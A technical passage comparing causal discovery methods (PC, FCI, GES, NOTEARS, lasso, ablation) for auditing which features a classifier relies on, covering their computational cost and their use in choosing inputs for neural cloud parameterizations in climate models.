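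Randomization removes confounding but not selection bias. Versteeg and colleagues give an example from biology, where researchers grow cells for many generations before measuring their genes. The fastest-growing cells take over, so the researchers mostly measure those. If genes A and B both affect growth, they become correlated among the survivors. Switching off A at random doesn't prevent this, because the cells that survive without A may be those with an unusually active B.

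Versteeg and colleagues simulated 200 systems with the same graph, with and without selection. All the methods found nearly all of the roughly 200 true relations that the researchers had built in for them to find. Their false positives were very different:

| Method | False positives without selection | False positives with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 1 | 225 |
| LCD | 2 | 595 |
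| Y structures | 0 | 2 |

The researchers chose a graph on which LCD was known to fail, so these numbers measure how badly selection can distort a method's results, not how often it does so. The good result for Y structures has a theoretical basis, since Versteeg and colleagues proved that a Y structure still identifies a cause under selection. They also proved that no pattern of independences among only three variables can do this. Selection also makes FCI's edges harder to interpret, and Versteeg and colleagues knew of no general criterion for reading causes from its graph when selection may be present.

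Editing a model's input avoids most of this problem. How an image entered the archive can't change what the model does when someone replaces the marker in that image, although the average effect may differ for images outside the archive.

### An early search for causal signals in images

In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) asked whether ordinary photographs contain evidence about what causes what. They trained a small network on artificial scatterplots of two variables to predict which one was the cause. The network identified the cause correctly for 79% of 100 real pairs, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

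Lopez-Paz and colleagues then applied the direction-finding network to photographs containing 20 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. One network computed 512 features for each photograph, and another scored each kind of object. For every pair of feature and object, they gave the direction-finding network a scatterplot of the two scores. They called a feature causal if it seemed to cause the object's presence, as a road might cause a car to be there, and anticausal if the object seemed to cause the feature, as a car causes its wheels to be there.

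Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected anticausal features to lie mostly inside the object. To check, they blacked out either the object or its surroundings and measured how much each feature changed. Among the top 1% of features in each group, about five features, the anticausal ones depended more on the object than the causal ones did for all 20 kinds of object. Among the top 20%, this held for 16 of the 20. Ordinary correlations didn't reproduce the pattern. They put the probability of the top 1% result arising by chance at about one in a million, but this treats the 20 comparisons as independent, even though they share the same features and many of the same photographs.

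The result suggests that the scatterplots contain some information about causal direction, but it doesn't show which of the inferred directions are correct. The researchers had no control over confounding or selection. In preliminary tests on pairs of objects, the strongest relations included "television causes sofa". Living rooms often contain both, which could explain the relation even if neither affects the other.

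The verdicts also don't show what a classifier relies on. The scores stand in for things in the scene, such as wheels and cars. Lopez-Paz and colleagues say the object classifier is built on top of the 512 features, so any influence inside the network would run from the feature to the object's score, even for a feature they call anticausal.

### Data that would settle a doubtful edge

When FCI returns marker o→ output, the most useful extra data depend on what the auditor can change:

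| What the auditor can do | Data to collect | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | The same images with only the marker changed | A change in the output shows reliance |
| Submit new images to a private model | Images whose markers were assigned at random | A correlation between marker and output shows reliance |
| Add columns to old records | The technician, or the missing severity of disease | If the technician predicts the marker but not the output, the marker is not a cause |
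| Obtain records from other hospitals | The same features where their links differ | Invariant causal prediction may identify the marker as a cause |

The first option needs the least data. For model A, a single edited image would show the change of 0.5. Random markers require more images but work without access to the model's code. They also remove the link between marker and disease, so a missing severity score no longer matters. The auditor must keep every image in the analysis, because dropping some based on the result could reintroduce selection bias.

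Testing for an edge between the marker and the label requires different data, because editing an image after someone has labelled it can't change the label. The hospital could assign markers at random before the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist's labels still depended on the marker, the marker would be a cause of the label.

Without new data, an auditor can still look for signs that the graph is wrong. In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024) propose hiding the joint data on two variables from the discovery algorithm. They use its output to predict one variable from the other, then compare the prediction with the hidden data. A bad prediction is stronger evidence against the output than a good prediction is for it, because a wrong graph may also predict well.

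## How the cost of each method grows with the number of features

The audits of image and text classifiers used FCI on 7 to 26 features. A sparse autoencoder can produce 16,384 features from a single layer of a language model, and some methods are too slow to use on that many, even if their assumptions hold.

### PC and the number of neighbours

PC's first round tests every pair of variables once, which means about 134 million tests for 16,384 features. If the relations are linear, each test needs only one entry of a correlation matrix, and a modern GPU can compute the whole matrix from 10,000 cases in seconds.

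The later rounds are the expensive ones. In the worst case, PC tests every pair given every set of up to k other variables, where k is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) gives this upper bound on the number of tests for p variables:

p(p − 1)^(k+1) / 2

In the worst case, PC tests every pair of variables given every set of up to k other variables. For k = 3, that is 777 million tests for 100 variables and about 10²⁰ for 16,384. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) warn in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* that such bounds may be very loose. They could run PC on hundreds or thousands of variables when the graph was sparse.

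The number of neighbours matters so much because PC has to confirm each true edge. If a variable has k neighbours and the tests are correct, all k edges stay, and PC tests each of them given every subset of the other k − 1 neighbours. There are 2^(k−1) such subsets. In an audit, every feature that the model relies on is a neighbour of the output, so the output may have more neighbours than any other variable:

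| Features the model relies on | Tests to confirm their edges to the output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 10.5 million |
| 30 | 16 billion |

Kalisch and Bühlmann nevertheless report that PC can handle some graphs in which a variable has 30 neighbours. This is probably because tests on limited samples delete many true edges early, which saves time but makes the graph less accurate.

Chance correlations increase the number of tests. Even if all 16,384 features were unrelated, about 6.7 million pairs would appear correlated in a first round of tests at the 5% level. Each feature would have about 819 false neighbours, and the second round could take 11 billion tests. A level of 0.01% would leave only about 13,000 false edges, but PC would miss more weak effects.

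### Searching only for the causes of the output

An auditor who only wants the causes of the output can skip tests between pairs of features, which cuts the first round to 16,384 tests. If the list of features includes all the output's direct causes, later rounds can draw their conditioning sets from the features still linked to the output. But at the 5% level, about 819 unrelated features would remain after the first round, so the second round could take 670,000 tests and the third 274 million.

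The auditor can avoid the later rounds by testing whether each feature is independent of the output given all the others, which takes 16,384 tests in total. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) point out in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that one test per edge is enough if we already know the causal order. For edges into the output, we only need to know that the output comes last.

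If a model is linear, ordinary regression also shows which features it depends on. With 16,384 features, inverting the covariance matrix takes about 16,384³, or 4.4 trillion, steps, which a GPU can do in seconds, and the inverse provides all the tests at once. However, the standard test needs more than 16,386 cases to work, and many more to detect weak effects.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues prove that without a known order, any method based only on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests, which grows exponentially with s. Here s is the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is linked by an edge whose direction the independences don't determine. Their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, needs a number of tests exponential in s rather than k. This can be a big improvement, because in one of their examples s is 2 although one variable is connected to almost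 all the others.

### FCI and nonlinear tests

FCI's extra stage also conditions on variables that aren't neighbours. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) explains that the candidates can include nearly all p variables even when each variable has only a few neighbours, so the number of subsets can approach 2^p. In practice, this stage often takes by far the most computation of any part of the algorithm but usually removes very few edges.

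Claassen and colleagues modified FCI so that the number of tests grows at most as p^(2(k+2)). For 100 variables and k = 3, this bound is 10²⁰ tests, compared with 10¹⁰ for PC. A variant called RFCI skips the extra stage. Its conclusions are still correct if the test results are correct, but it may leave more edges undetermined. Limiting the size of the conditioning sets also reduces the number of tests. With 26 features and the output, and conditioning sets of at most four variables, as in the bird study, there are only about 5.4 million possible tests.

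Peng and colleagues found that FCI took 85 seconds on 100 variables with 1,000 cases. They also ran it on sparser graphs with 1,000 variables, but left it out of experiments with 20,000 cases because it took too long. More data probably slows FCI down because its independence tests detect more dependences, which leaves more neighbours to condition on.

Running time depends on how long each test takes as well as on the number of tests. Once the correlation matrix has been computed, the time needed to calculate a partial correlation doesn't depend on the number of cases. Kernel tests, which can detect nonlinear dependence, compare every case with every other, so n cases require n² comparisons. A conditional kernel test usually also inverts an n × n matrix, which takes about n³ steps. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 cases therefore makes each such test about 1,000 times slower. At a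 tenth of a second per test, the 11 billion tests in PC's second round would take one processor 35 years. Approximate kernel tests are much faster but somewhat less accurate.

### GES and NOTEARS

GES begins by scoring all 134 million pairs. A simple implementation scores them all again after adding each edge, so the number of scores grows as p³ even if the graph has about as many edges as variables. GES also scores each possible edge X → Y together with different subsets of the variables linked to Y by undirected edges but not linked to X. Ten such variables have 1,024 subsets. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes GES as slow above about 50 variables. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) cites a later variant in which the number of scores grows only polynomially.

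NOTEARS avoids searching through subsets of variables, but each optimization step computes a matrix exponential, which involves multiplying p × p matrices, where p is the number of variables. Each of the p² entries in a product is a sum of p terms, so the amount of computation grows as p³. One matrix product takes a million multiplications for 100 variables and 4.4 trillion for 16,384. Zheng and colleagues typically needed fewer than ten rounds of optimization, each with many steps, but they give no upper limit on the number of steps.

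In the timings by Peng and colleagues, NOTEARS took 36 minutes on 100 variables and 3 hours on 1,000. The time increased only fivefold, perhaps because the larger graphs had fewer edges per variable and the computation in each step didn't yet take up most of the running time. If the time grew as the cube of the number of variables beyond 1,000, a run on 16,384 variables would take about a year and a half.

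### Fast greedy search on a million variables

Ramsey (2015), in *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables*, made GES much faster by keeping a sorted list of possible edges. After adding an edge, his version rescores only the edges that touch the two newly connected variables. He also divided the scoring among several processors. For sparse graphs, the total computation then grows roughly as the square of the number of variables. A laptop took 2.7 minutes on 20,000 simulated variables and 50 minutes on 100,000.

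A year later, Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (*A million variables and more*, 2016) ran the method on a million variables in 11 hours, using 120 processors. It found 95% of the real connections, and 94% of the connections it reported were real. Its arrows were right 83% of the time.

These graphs were very sparse, averaging one edge per variable, with linear effects, normal noise and no hidden common causes. With 30,000 variables, doubling the number of edges from 30,000 to 60,000 increased the time from 54 seconds to 3.4 minutes and reduced the share of real connections found from 95% to 87%. The search also never considered adding an edge between two uncorrelated variables. This saved time, but the search would miss the dependence on C in a model that outputs C − S.

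The method took much longer on real data. Ramsey and colleagues applied it to brain scans with about 51,000 locations. The largest search took 14 hours on 24 nodes of a supercomputer and found 127,533 connections. At the same penalty setting, the laptop had needed 12.5 minutes for 50,000 simulated variables. Searches with a lower penalty, which would have allowed more connections, weren't feasible.

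Ramsey and colleagues also tested a version that searches only around one chosen variable. On the million-variable problem, it took 43 seconds on a laptop and found two of the three connections it sought. This version suits an audit better than the full search, but the model's output may still be difficult to search around. They explain that the search handles a highly connected variable better when it causes many others than when it has many causes, and a model's output is always the second kind.

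### CauScale

CauScale moves most of the computation into training. The network reads a data table and the inverse of its covariance matrix, then predicts the probability of every edge. To save time, it repeatedly averages its internal representations of pairs of cases as it processes them. Peng and colleagues trained it on simulated graphs with up to 500 variables and tested it on graphs with up to 1,000:

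| Simulated data | Variables | True edges | Errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | 100 | 400 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Linear effects | 1,000 | 2,000 | 230 | 0.8 |
| Polynomial effects | 100 | 400 | 252 | 0.04 |
| Polynomial effects | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,985 | 0.8 |
| Gene activity | 200 | 400 | 337 | 2.5 |

A graph with no edges makes as many errors as there are true edges. CauScale made far fewer errors than this empty graph on linear effects, but about twice as many as the empty graph on 1,000 variables with polynomial effects, which were not in its training data.

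CauScale was 13,000 times faster than NOTEARS on 1,000 variables, but this excludes about 40 hours of training on eight GPUs, which is as long as 13 runs of NOTEARS. Most of the data came from interventions on single variables. If NOTEARS and FCI received the same data, they were at a disadvantage, because they treat all the cases as coming from one undisturbed system. In tests with 100 variables and linear effects, CauScale did almost as well without interventions.

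CauScale's memory use would be a problem for autoencoder features. It stores 128 numbers for every ordered pair of variables. With 16,384 variables and four bytes per number, that takes 137 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the GPUs that Peng and colleagues used. The network needs more memory for its calculations.

### Lasso, training penalties and ablation

One pass of a lasso fit on n cases and p features takes about n × p multiplications. For 20,000 cases and 16,384 features, that is 328 million, so 100 passes take seconds on an ordinary computer. Trying 100 penalty strengths on ten splits of the data would take about an hour.

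A penalty added during training takes even less extra compute, because the model would be trained anyway. At each step, an L1 or L2 penalty needs only a few operations per weight, while processing a batch of 1,000 examples needs about 6,000 per weight. The penalty adds less than 0.1% to the compute for one training run, but trying five penalty strengths means training the model five times.

Ablation takes one run of the model per feature per prompt. For 16,384 features and 1,000 prompts, that is 16.4 million runs. With a language model of 2 billion parameters and prompts of 100 tokens, a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need about 18 hours. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the auditor can skip those runs. If 100 features are active on each prompt, the remaining runs would take about seven minutes. Redundant features require more runs because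 they have to be ablated together, and 100 active features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Gradients can provide a faster estimate. If a feature has activation a, the effect of deleting it is approximately

−a × (slope of the output with respect to a)

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the features at once and take about as much computation as three ordinary runs. The 1,000 prompts would take about 12 seconds. Just collecting a table of 20,000 cases for causal discovery requires 20,000 runs, nearly seven times as much computation as the slopes for all 1,000 prompts.

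The estimate is accurate only if the output responds roughly linearly to the feature's activation, a. Suppose the output equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a = 3 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although ablating the feature by setting a to 0 would lower the output by 1. It is therefore worth ablating the features with the largest estimates and a random sample of the rest.

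In the table, p is the number of features, n the number of cases and k the largest number of neighbours. The limits are rough and assume ordinary research hardware unless a supercomputer is listed.

| Method | What it computes | How the cost grows | What it assumes | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Independence tests given sets of neighbours | Up to about p^(k+2) | Faithfulness, no hidden common causes | Thousands of features in a sparse graph |
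| FCI | PC's tests, plus tests on larger sets | Up to 2^p | Faithfulness | Hundreds, or about 1,000 if sparse |
| Fast greedy search | Score of each possible edge | About p² if sparse | Linear effects, no hidden common causes | 100,000 if sparse, or a million on a supercomputer |
| NOTEARS | Matrix exponentials | p³ per step | Linear effects, suitable scale, no hidden common causes | About 1,000 |
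| CauScale | One pass through a trained network | p³ when p is large | Data like its training data, no hidden common causes | Tested up to 1,000 |
| Lasso | Repeated regression updates | n × p per pass | Suitable model form, no missing features | Hundreds of thousands |
| Training penalty | A few operations per weight | Number of weights | Useful features need less weight than shortcuts | The size of the model |
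| Ablation | One model run per feature | p × prompts | Access to the model, clean edits | Tens of thousands on 1,000 prompts |
| Gradient estimate | One forward and one backward pass | Number of prompts | Access to the model, nearly linear response | Millions |

### Expert time

Several of these methods can handle 16,384 features in less than a day, so the experts' work may take longer than the computation. At two minutes per feature, examining and naming all of them would take 546 hours, or about 14 working weeks. Features in photographs need even more work, because someone has to record them for every image. The bird study's 3,538 images, each with 312 attributes, required about 1.1 million answers, which would take 613 hours at two seconds each.

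When the features come from an autoencoder, ablation, gradient estimates or a lasso fit can reduce the work of naming them, because the auditor can measure all the effects first and then name only the features that matter. This isn't possible for macro-features such as wing shape, because someone has to record them before a regression or discovery algorithm can start.

Discovery algorithms also need experts to choose settings and judge the results. In the brain study, lowering the penalty from 40 to 4 increased the number of connections from 6,013 to 127,533. About 93% of the connections found at the strictest setting were still there at the loosest, so the stronger connections were fairly stable, but someone still had to decide whether the other roughly 120,000 were real.

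Language models can supply some of the background knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, say that adding this knowledge by hand is slow and prone to error. They asked a language model to draw the whole graph from descriptions of the variables, without any data. On a standard car-insurance problem with 52 true edges, it made 36 errors on average, while PC made 51 and GES made 72 using data from 100 cases. Such a graph may help an auditor work out which features cause the target, but not which ones a model uses.

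## Evidence from climate modelling

Climate researchers have tried causal discovery, lasso and a learned mask on the same problem of choosing a network's inputs before or during training, not on auditing a finished model. A network can't rely on a removed input, so the main questions are whether each method removes the right inputs and whether the network works better afterwards.

### Networks that stand in for clouds

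A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns that are typically 50–100 km wide. Clouds are much smaller, so the model approximates their effects with simplified formulas called parameterizations, which are a major source of error in climate projections. A neural network trained on a more detailed simulation can replace these formulas.

Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, trained such networks on data from SPCAM, a climate model that runs a small storm simulation inside each of its 8,192 columns. An ocean covers the whole simulated planet, and there are no seasons. Every 30 simulated minutes, the storm simulation and a radiation scheme take the state of each column and return its heating, moistening and rainfall. The networks have to predict these results:

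| | Variables | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 levels | 90 |
| | Surface pressure, incoming sunlight and two heat fluxes from the surface | 4 |
| Outputs | Heating and moistening at 30 levels | 60 |
| | Four radiation fluxes and rainfall | 5 |

Each of the 65 outputs has its own network, so each can have its own set of inputs.

Rising air links the levels of an atmospheric column, so their temperatures and humidities are strongly correlated. A network might therefore predict heating near the surface partly from temperatures in the stratosphere, far above the clouds. If those temperatures don't affect the heating, the network is relying on a non-causal correlation.

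### How PC1 ranked the inputs

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues chose inputs with PC1, the first half of a discovery method for time series called PCMCI. The second half, which they left out, retests each link given the earlier causes of both variables. Directions weren't a problem, because the inputs come before the outputs in time. For one output in one column, PC1 works as follows:

1. Start with all 94 inputs as candidate causes.
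2. Remove every input that has no significant correlation with the output.
3. Test each remaining input given the strongest of the other candidates, and remove it if the partial correlation is not significant at the 1% level.
4. Repeat with the two strongest, then the three strongest, until there are no more candidates to add.

In the earlier example, where the output depends only on C, PC1 removes S in step 3, as PC did.

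PC tests a pair of variables given every subset of their neighbours, but PC1 uses only one conditioning set per input in each round. That limits it to about 8,800 tests per output and column, even if it removes no inputs. In the last round, it tests each remaining input given all the others, which is equivalent to testing a coefficient in a linear regression, so PC1 is closer to lasso than the term "causal discovery" suggests.

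### How many inputs to keep

PC1 produced 8,192 lists of causes for each output, one per column. To combine them, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues calculated the share of columns in which PC1 had kept each input, then kept the inputs whose share was above a chosen quantile. A quantile of 0.59 keeps roughly the top 41% of inputs, whether their shares are large or small, so PC1 ranks the inputs but the choice of quantile largely determines how many remain.

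At a quantile of 0.59, the networks had 36 inputs on average. Keeping every input that PC1 had selected in more than 9% of columns gave almost the same number, 35. This suggests that PC1 had rejected some of the retained inputs in most columns. Those inputs could still be real causes, because some processes matter only in certain regions, and because PC1 may select one level in some columns and a nearly identical neighbouring level in others. But selection in so few columns is weak evidence for any particular input.

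In the main version, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues set a separate threshold for each output by training 20 networks, with quantiles from 0 to 0.95, and choosing the one with the lowest error on validation data. The chosen networks had 48 inputs on average, about half the total. The choice of inputs therefore depended partly on prediction error, as it does when someone tunes a lasso.

### Whether the assumptions hold

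Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues state that a causal reading requires causal sufficiency, the Markov condition and faithfulness. Causal sufficiency is doubtful here because the storm's internal state affects both the inputs and the outputs but isn't included in the table. The storm simulation runs continuously, so a storm that has already warmed the column may still be heating it in the next time step. PC1 may therefore keep an input that only indicates that a storm is under way. The researchers assume that this memory of earlier time steps is of secondary importance.

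The inputs also leave out ozone, which absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere. Every coupled model with a neural network had temperature errors there, and Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues think the missing ozone is very likely involved. If ozone varied over time within a column, it could also make stratospheric temperature look like a cause of heating.

PC1's tests were linear. The researchers argue that a linear model captures the relations well enough over 30 minutes. However, accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the nonlinear steps from their networks. Relations might still be close to linear within a single column, where conditions vary less than across the planet, but nobody tested this.

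### Lasso on the same data

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues also selected inputs with lasso, setting the penalty to keep about as many inputs as the main PC1 version. On stored test data, the lasso and PC1 networks were both about as accurate as networks with all 94 inputs. Networks with 36 inputs chosen by plain correlation or at random were less accurate. The choice of inputs therefore matters, but this test doesn't favour PC1 over lasso.

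The methods differed in which inputs they kept. Both linked heating and moistening mainly to conditions at nearby levels. Lasso also linked heating and moistening in the lower atmosphere to conditions in the stratosphere, links that the researchers call clearly spurious.

This comparison wasn't quite fair to lasso, because PC1 analysed each column separately, which holds latitude fixed, while lasso analysed all the columns together. Stratospheric temperature and convection both vary with latitude, so latitude could produce the links that lasso found. Running lasso separately in each column and combining the results as was done for PC1 would show whether those links came from the method or from pooling the columns.

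Some of these links may be real. The outputs include heating by radiation, and layers of air exchange infrared radiation, so the stratosphere can have some effect on the air below. That effect may be very small, but its size can't be determined from a list of physically plausible links.

### Running the networks inside the climate model

A network that does well on stored data may fail when coupled to a climate model, because its outputs change the state that it receives as input at the next step. Small errors can accumulate until the network meets conditions that it never saw in training. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues therefore coupled several versions to the climate model and compared a year of each with SPCAM. One test was whether the model produced a single band of heavy tropical rain, as SPCAM does:

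| Version | Average inputs per output | Accuracy on stored data | Result when coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all outputs (2018) | 94 | Similar | Stable, with one rain band |
| 65 networks, no selection | 94 | Similar | Stable, but with two rain bands, too little rain and cold tropics |
| PC1, one threshold for all outputs | 36 | Similar | Stable, but with two rain bands |
| PC1, one threshold per output | 48 | Similar | Stable, with one rain band and slightly too much rain there |
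| Lasso | About 48 | Similar | Not run |

The fourth version is the study's main success. It matched SPCAM's temperature, rainfall and radiation much more closely than the version without selection did.

The other rows make it difficult to credit causal discovery for this. The earlier network in the first row, by Stephan Rasp and colleagues, used all the inputs and also reproduced SPCAM's climate well. The network in the third row used PC1 and had some of the same problems as a network with no input selection. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues suggest that its threshold was too strict and removed real causes. They also found that some versions with a single threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 were unstable, as were simpler networks with the best PC1 inputs.

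Training involves randomness, and networks that score equally well on stored data can behave very differently once coupled. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that training many networks without selection could produce one at least as good as the 2018 model. They report only one coupled result for each main version, so the difference between the second and fourth rows could be partly due to chance.

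Running 65 separate networks also made the coupled model about as slow as SPCAM and about 20 times slower than the 2018 version. The version without selection was just as slow, so the slowdown comes from giving each output its own network.

### A climate 4 degrees warmer

If PC1 removes correlations that hold only in today's climate, networks that use the inputs it selects should do better in a different climate. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues tested this with stored data from simulations in which the sea surface was up to 4 K warmer or cooler. The PC1 networks did no better than those with all 94 inputs, and both did poorly in the warmer climate.

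Choosing the right inputs doesn't teach a network how to respond to values it hasn't seen. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or roughly 30% more after 4 degrees, so a network that correctly uses humidity would still have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

PC1 selected nearly the same inputs when the researchers ran it on data from the warmer and cooler climates, though about 5% of the links between distant levels were inconsistent. The selection is therefore fairly stable. This stability is weaker evidence that the inputs are causes, because a correlation can also persist across climates if whatever produces it persists.

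### Judging plausibility with SHAP

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues used SHAP to examine what the trained networks had learned. In the version without input selection, temperatures throughout the atmosphere had SHAP scores for the predictions of heating and moistening near the surface, in no clear pattern. Most of these links were missing from the PC1 version, and the inputs that PC1 had kept received higher scores.

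The missing links don't show that PC1 selected the right inputs. The network never receives the removed inputs, so their SHAP scores would be zero even if PC1 had removed them by mistake. The result for the version without selection is more informative because it suggests that a network given every input relies on correlations. A direct test would be to change one stratospheric temperature, hold the other 93 inputs fixed and rerun the network.

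### Learning a mask during training

Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, replaced PC1 with a penalty. They used the same data and almost the same networks. Their method, PCMasking, has four steps:

1. Add an input layer with a 94 × 94 matrix of weights, and train for nine passes through the data with an L1 penalty on that matrix.
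2. For each input, square its 94 weights, add them up and take the square root. This number, the column norm, measures how strongly the input feeds into the network.
3. Choose a threshold, and create a mask that is 1 for inputs with norms above it and 0 for the rest.
4. Replace the input layer with the mask, drop the penalty and train for another nine passes.

A zero in the mask stops an input from affecting the output at all. But later layers can amplify small first-layer weights, so step 3 could still remove an input that affects the output.

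Kühbacher and colleagues chose the threshold for each output by trying 20 values and keeping the one with the lowest training error. The best networks consistently used the larger thresholds, although the differences in error were small. Kühbacher and colleagues take this as a sign that the physical causes are sufficient for accurate predictions. That is reasonable, but other inputs that predict well could also be sufficient.

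The masked networks were nearly as accurate as the PC1 networks on stored data. Both were least accurate in the lower atmosphere, probably because turbulence there is partly random. SHAP showed that the mask had also removed the scattered links to the stratosphere. Kühbacher and colleagues didn't couple their networks to the climate model, so the comparison doesn't measure stability.

They consider their method more physically accurate than PC1 in that it selected no inputs for moistening in the stratosphere, where the air is dry and convection rarely reaches. But the penalty may have removed those inputs only because the moistening values there are small. Moistening was multiplied by the same constant at every level, so the stratospheric values stayed tiny. Predicting them better would hardly reduce the squared error, while any nonzero weight would still add to the penalty. Rerunning the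 method with each output rescaled to variance 1 would show whether it still selects no inputs.

Kühbacher and colleagues also trained networks on the warmer climate. The selected inputs stayed mostly the same in the lower atmosphere, but those for moistening shifted upwards at around 100 hPa, the pressure near the top of tropical clouds. Kühbacher and colleagues call this shift strong evidence that the method finds real causes, because convection reaches higher in a warmer climate. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues had found it reassuring that PC1's inputs hardly changed. Both interpretations make physical sense, but if stability and change can both count as confirmation, this test can do little to distinguish good selections from bad ones.

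### The claim of a third of the cost

Kühbacher and colleagues report that their method needs only about a third of the computing resources of the PC1 approach. According to their supplement, training 65 networks takes about 25 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs, whichever method selects the inputs. The PC1 approach also requires running PC1, which takes 46 seconds per column and output on one processor core, or about 53 node-hours on a machine with 128 cores. This brings its total to about 78 node-hours, compared with 25 for their method.

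The comparison counts an hour on a machine without GPUs as equal to an hour on one with four, which probably overstates the computation PC1 needs. It also leaves out the tuning of both methods. Tuning the mask means training each of 65 networks at 20 thresholds, which takes about 867 GPU-hours at 40 minutes per run. The comparison includes only 100 GPU-hours (25 node-hours) for the mask.

Tuning PC1 was expensive too, because it also required 20 networks per output, each trained from the start. The supplement's figures allow a rough comparison:

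| What the total includes | PC1 (node-hours) | Mask (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, already chosen | 78 | 25 |
| All 20 thresholds | 553 | 229 |
| All 20 thresholds at each of six penalty strengths | 553 | 1,373 |

Kühbacher and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, but they don't say whether they repeated the whole threshold search for each. The mask therefore takes a little under half as much computation as PC1 if the penalty strength is known, but could take more than twice as much if it isn't.

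Choosing inputs with lasso would take much less computation than either. Most of that computation would go to the correlations among 94 inputs over 45 million cases, which take about 400 billion multiplications. The same correlations could be used for all 65 outputs. On the stored data, the inputs chosen with lasso were also about as good for prediction.

### Tests against known graphs

The true causal graph for SPCAM's clouds is unknown, so neither study could count the errors in its graph. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues, 2025) checks the results of discovery methods against known graphs, but for a different task. Its model, PICABU, imitates a whole climate model by predicting next month's surface temperatures from those of the previous five months. PICABU groups the map into regions, represents each region by a hidden variable, and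 learns a graph of how these variables affect one another.

PICABU builds on CDSD, which Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*. Both assume that each point on the map depends on only one hidden variable. CDSD keeps the graph sparse with a penalty, while PICABU limits the number of edges. The third method, Varimax-PCMCI, first finds the regions with a form of principal component analysis and then runs PCMCI on them.

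Hickman and colleagues generated 12 artificial datasets with 4, 25 or 100 hidden variables. The number of edges ranged from one per variable to about half of all possible edges. PICABU recovered the graphs slightly better than CDSD, and Varimax-PCMCI was less accurate. They didn't run Varimax-PCMCI with 100 variables because it would have needed too much computation.

This is not clear evidence that penalties beat independence tests. Hickman and colleagues think Varimax-PCMCI did worse because it finds the regions before it considers the graph, and may therefore mix several variables. PCMCI would then be testing the wrong variables. They could have checked this by giving PCMCI the true regions. In Brouillard and colleagues' simulations, Varimax-PCMCI's graphs had slightly fewer errors than CDSD's when the hidden variables affected one another nonlinearly but the map depended on them linearly,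 while CDSD had a clear advantage when the map depended on them nonlinearly.

The tests were also easier than real problems because they relied on information that a researcher with real data would not have. All three methods received the true number of hidden variables and the expected number of edges, and Hickman and colleagues chose CDSD's penalty strength by checking which value gave the most accurate graph.

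### Imitating a real climate model

Hickman and colleagues then trained PICABU on 800 years of monthly temperatures from NorESM2, a widely used climate model. They compared long simulations with those of Varimax-PCMCI, to which they had added a regression for making predictions, and a vision transformer, a network that learns no causal graph. The values below are for rescaled temperatures with the seasons removed. The spectral distance measures how far the strengths of fast and slow variations are from those in NorESM2, so lower is better:

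| | NorESM2 | PICABU | Varimax-PCMCI | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature: standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Global temperature: range | 1.36 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 4.91 |
| Global temperature: spectral distance | 0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| El Niño index: standard deviation | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| El Niño index: range | 5.73 | 5.99 | 3.45 | 6.26 |
| El Niño index: spectral distance | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

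PICABU comes closest to NorESM2 in the size of El Niño's variations, and Hickman and colleagues conclude that it also comes closest overall. However, PICABU overestimates the variation in global temperature about as much as Varimax-PCMCI underestimates it, and Varimax-PCMCI has the lower spectral distance on both measures. CDSD recovered the artificial graphs well, but its climate simulations diverged, so learning an accurate graph from simple data doesn't guarantee a stable climate simulation.

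PICABU also diverged without its limit on the number of edges. In another test, Hickman and colleagues trained versions with and without the limit on the pre-industrial climate, then gave them starting conditions from the warmer years 2070–2100. The two versions made similar predictions for the pre-industrial climate, but the one with the limit did better with the warmer starting conditions. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues had found no such benefit from PC1.

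The two results don't necessarily conflict, since PICABU predicted only one month ahead and had a different task. We also don't know whether PICABU improved because its graph was correct or because it was sparse. Testing a version with an equally sparse random graph would help distinguish these explanations.

Hickman and colleagues also intervened on the trained model by raising the hidden variable for the eastern tropical Pacific before a warm month in 1851. The model then predicted even higher temperatures around the world. This shows that PICABU's predictions rely on that variable. They would have to make the same change in NorESM2 to find out whether it would respond in the same way.

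### Removing inputs by hand in ICON

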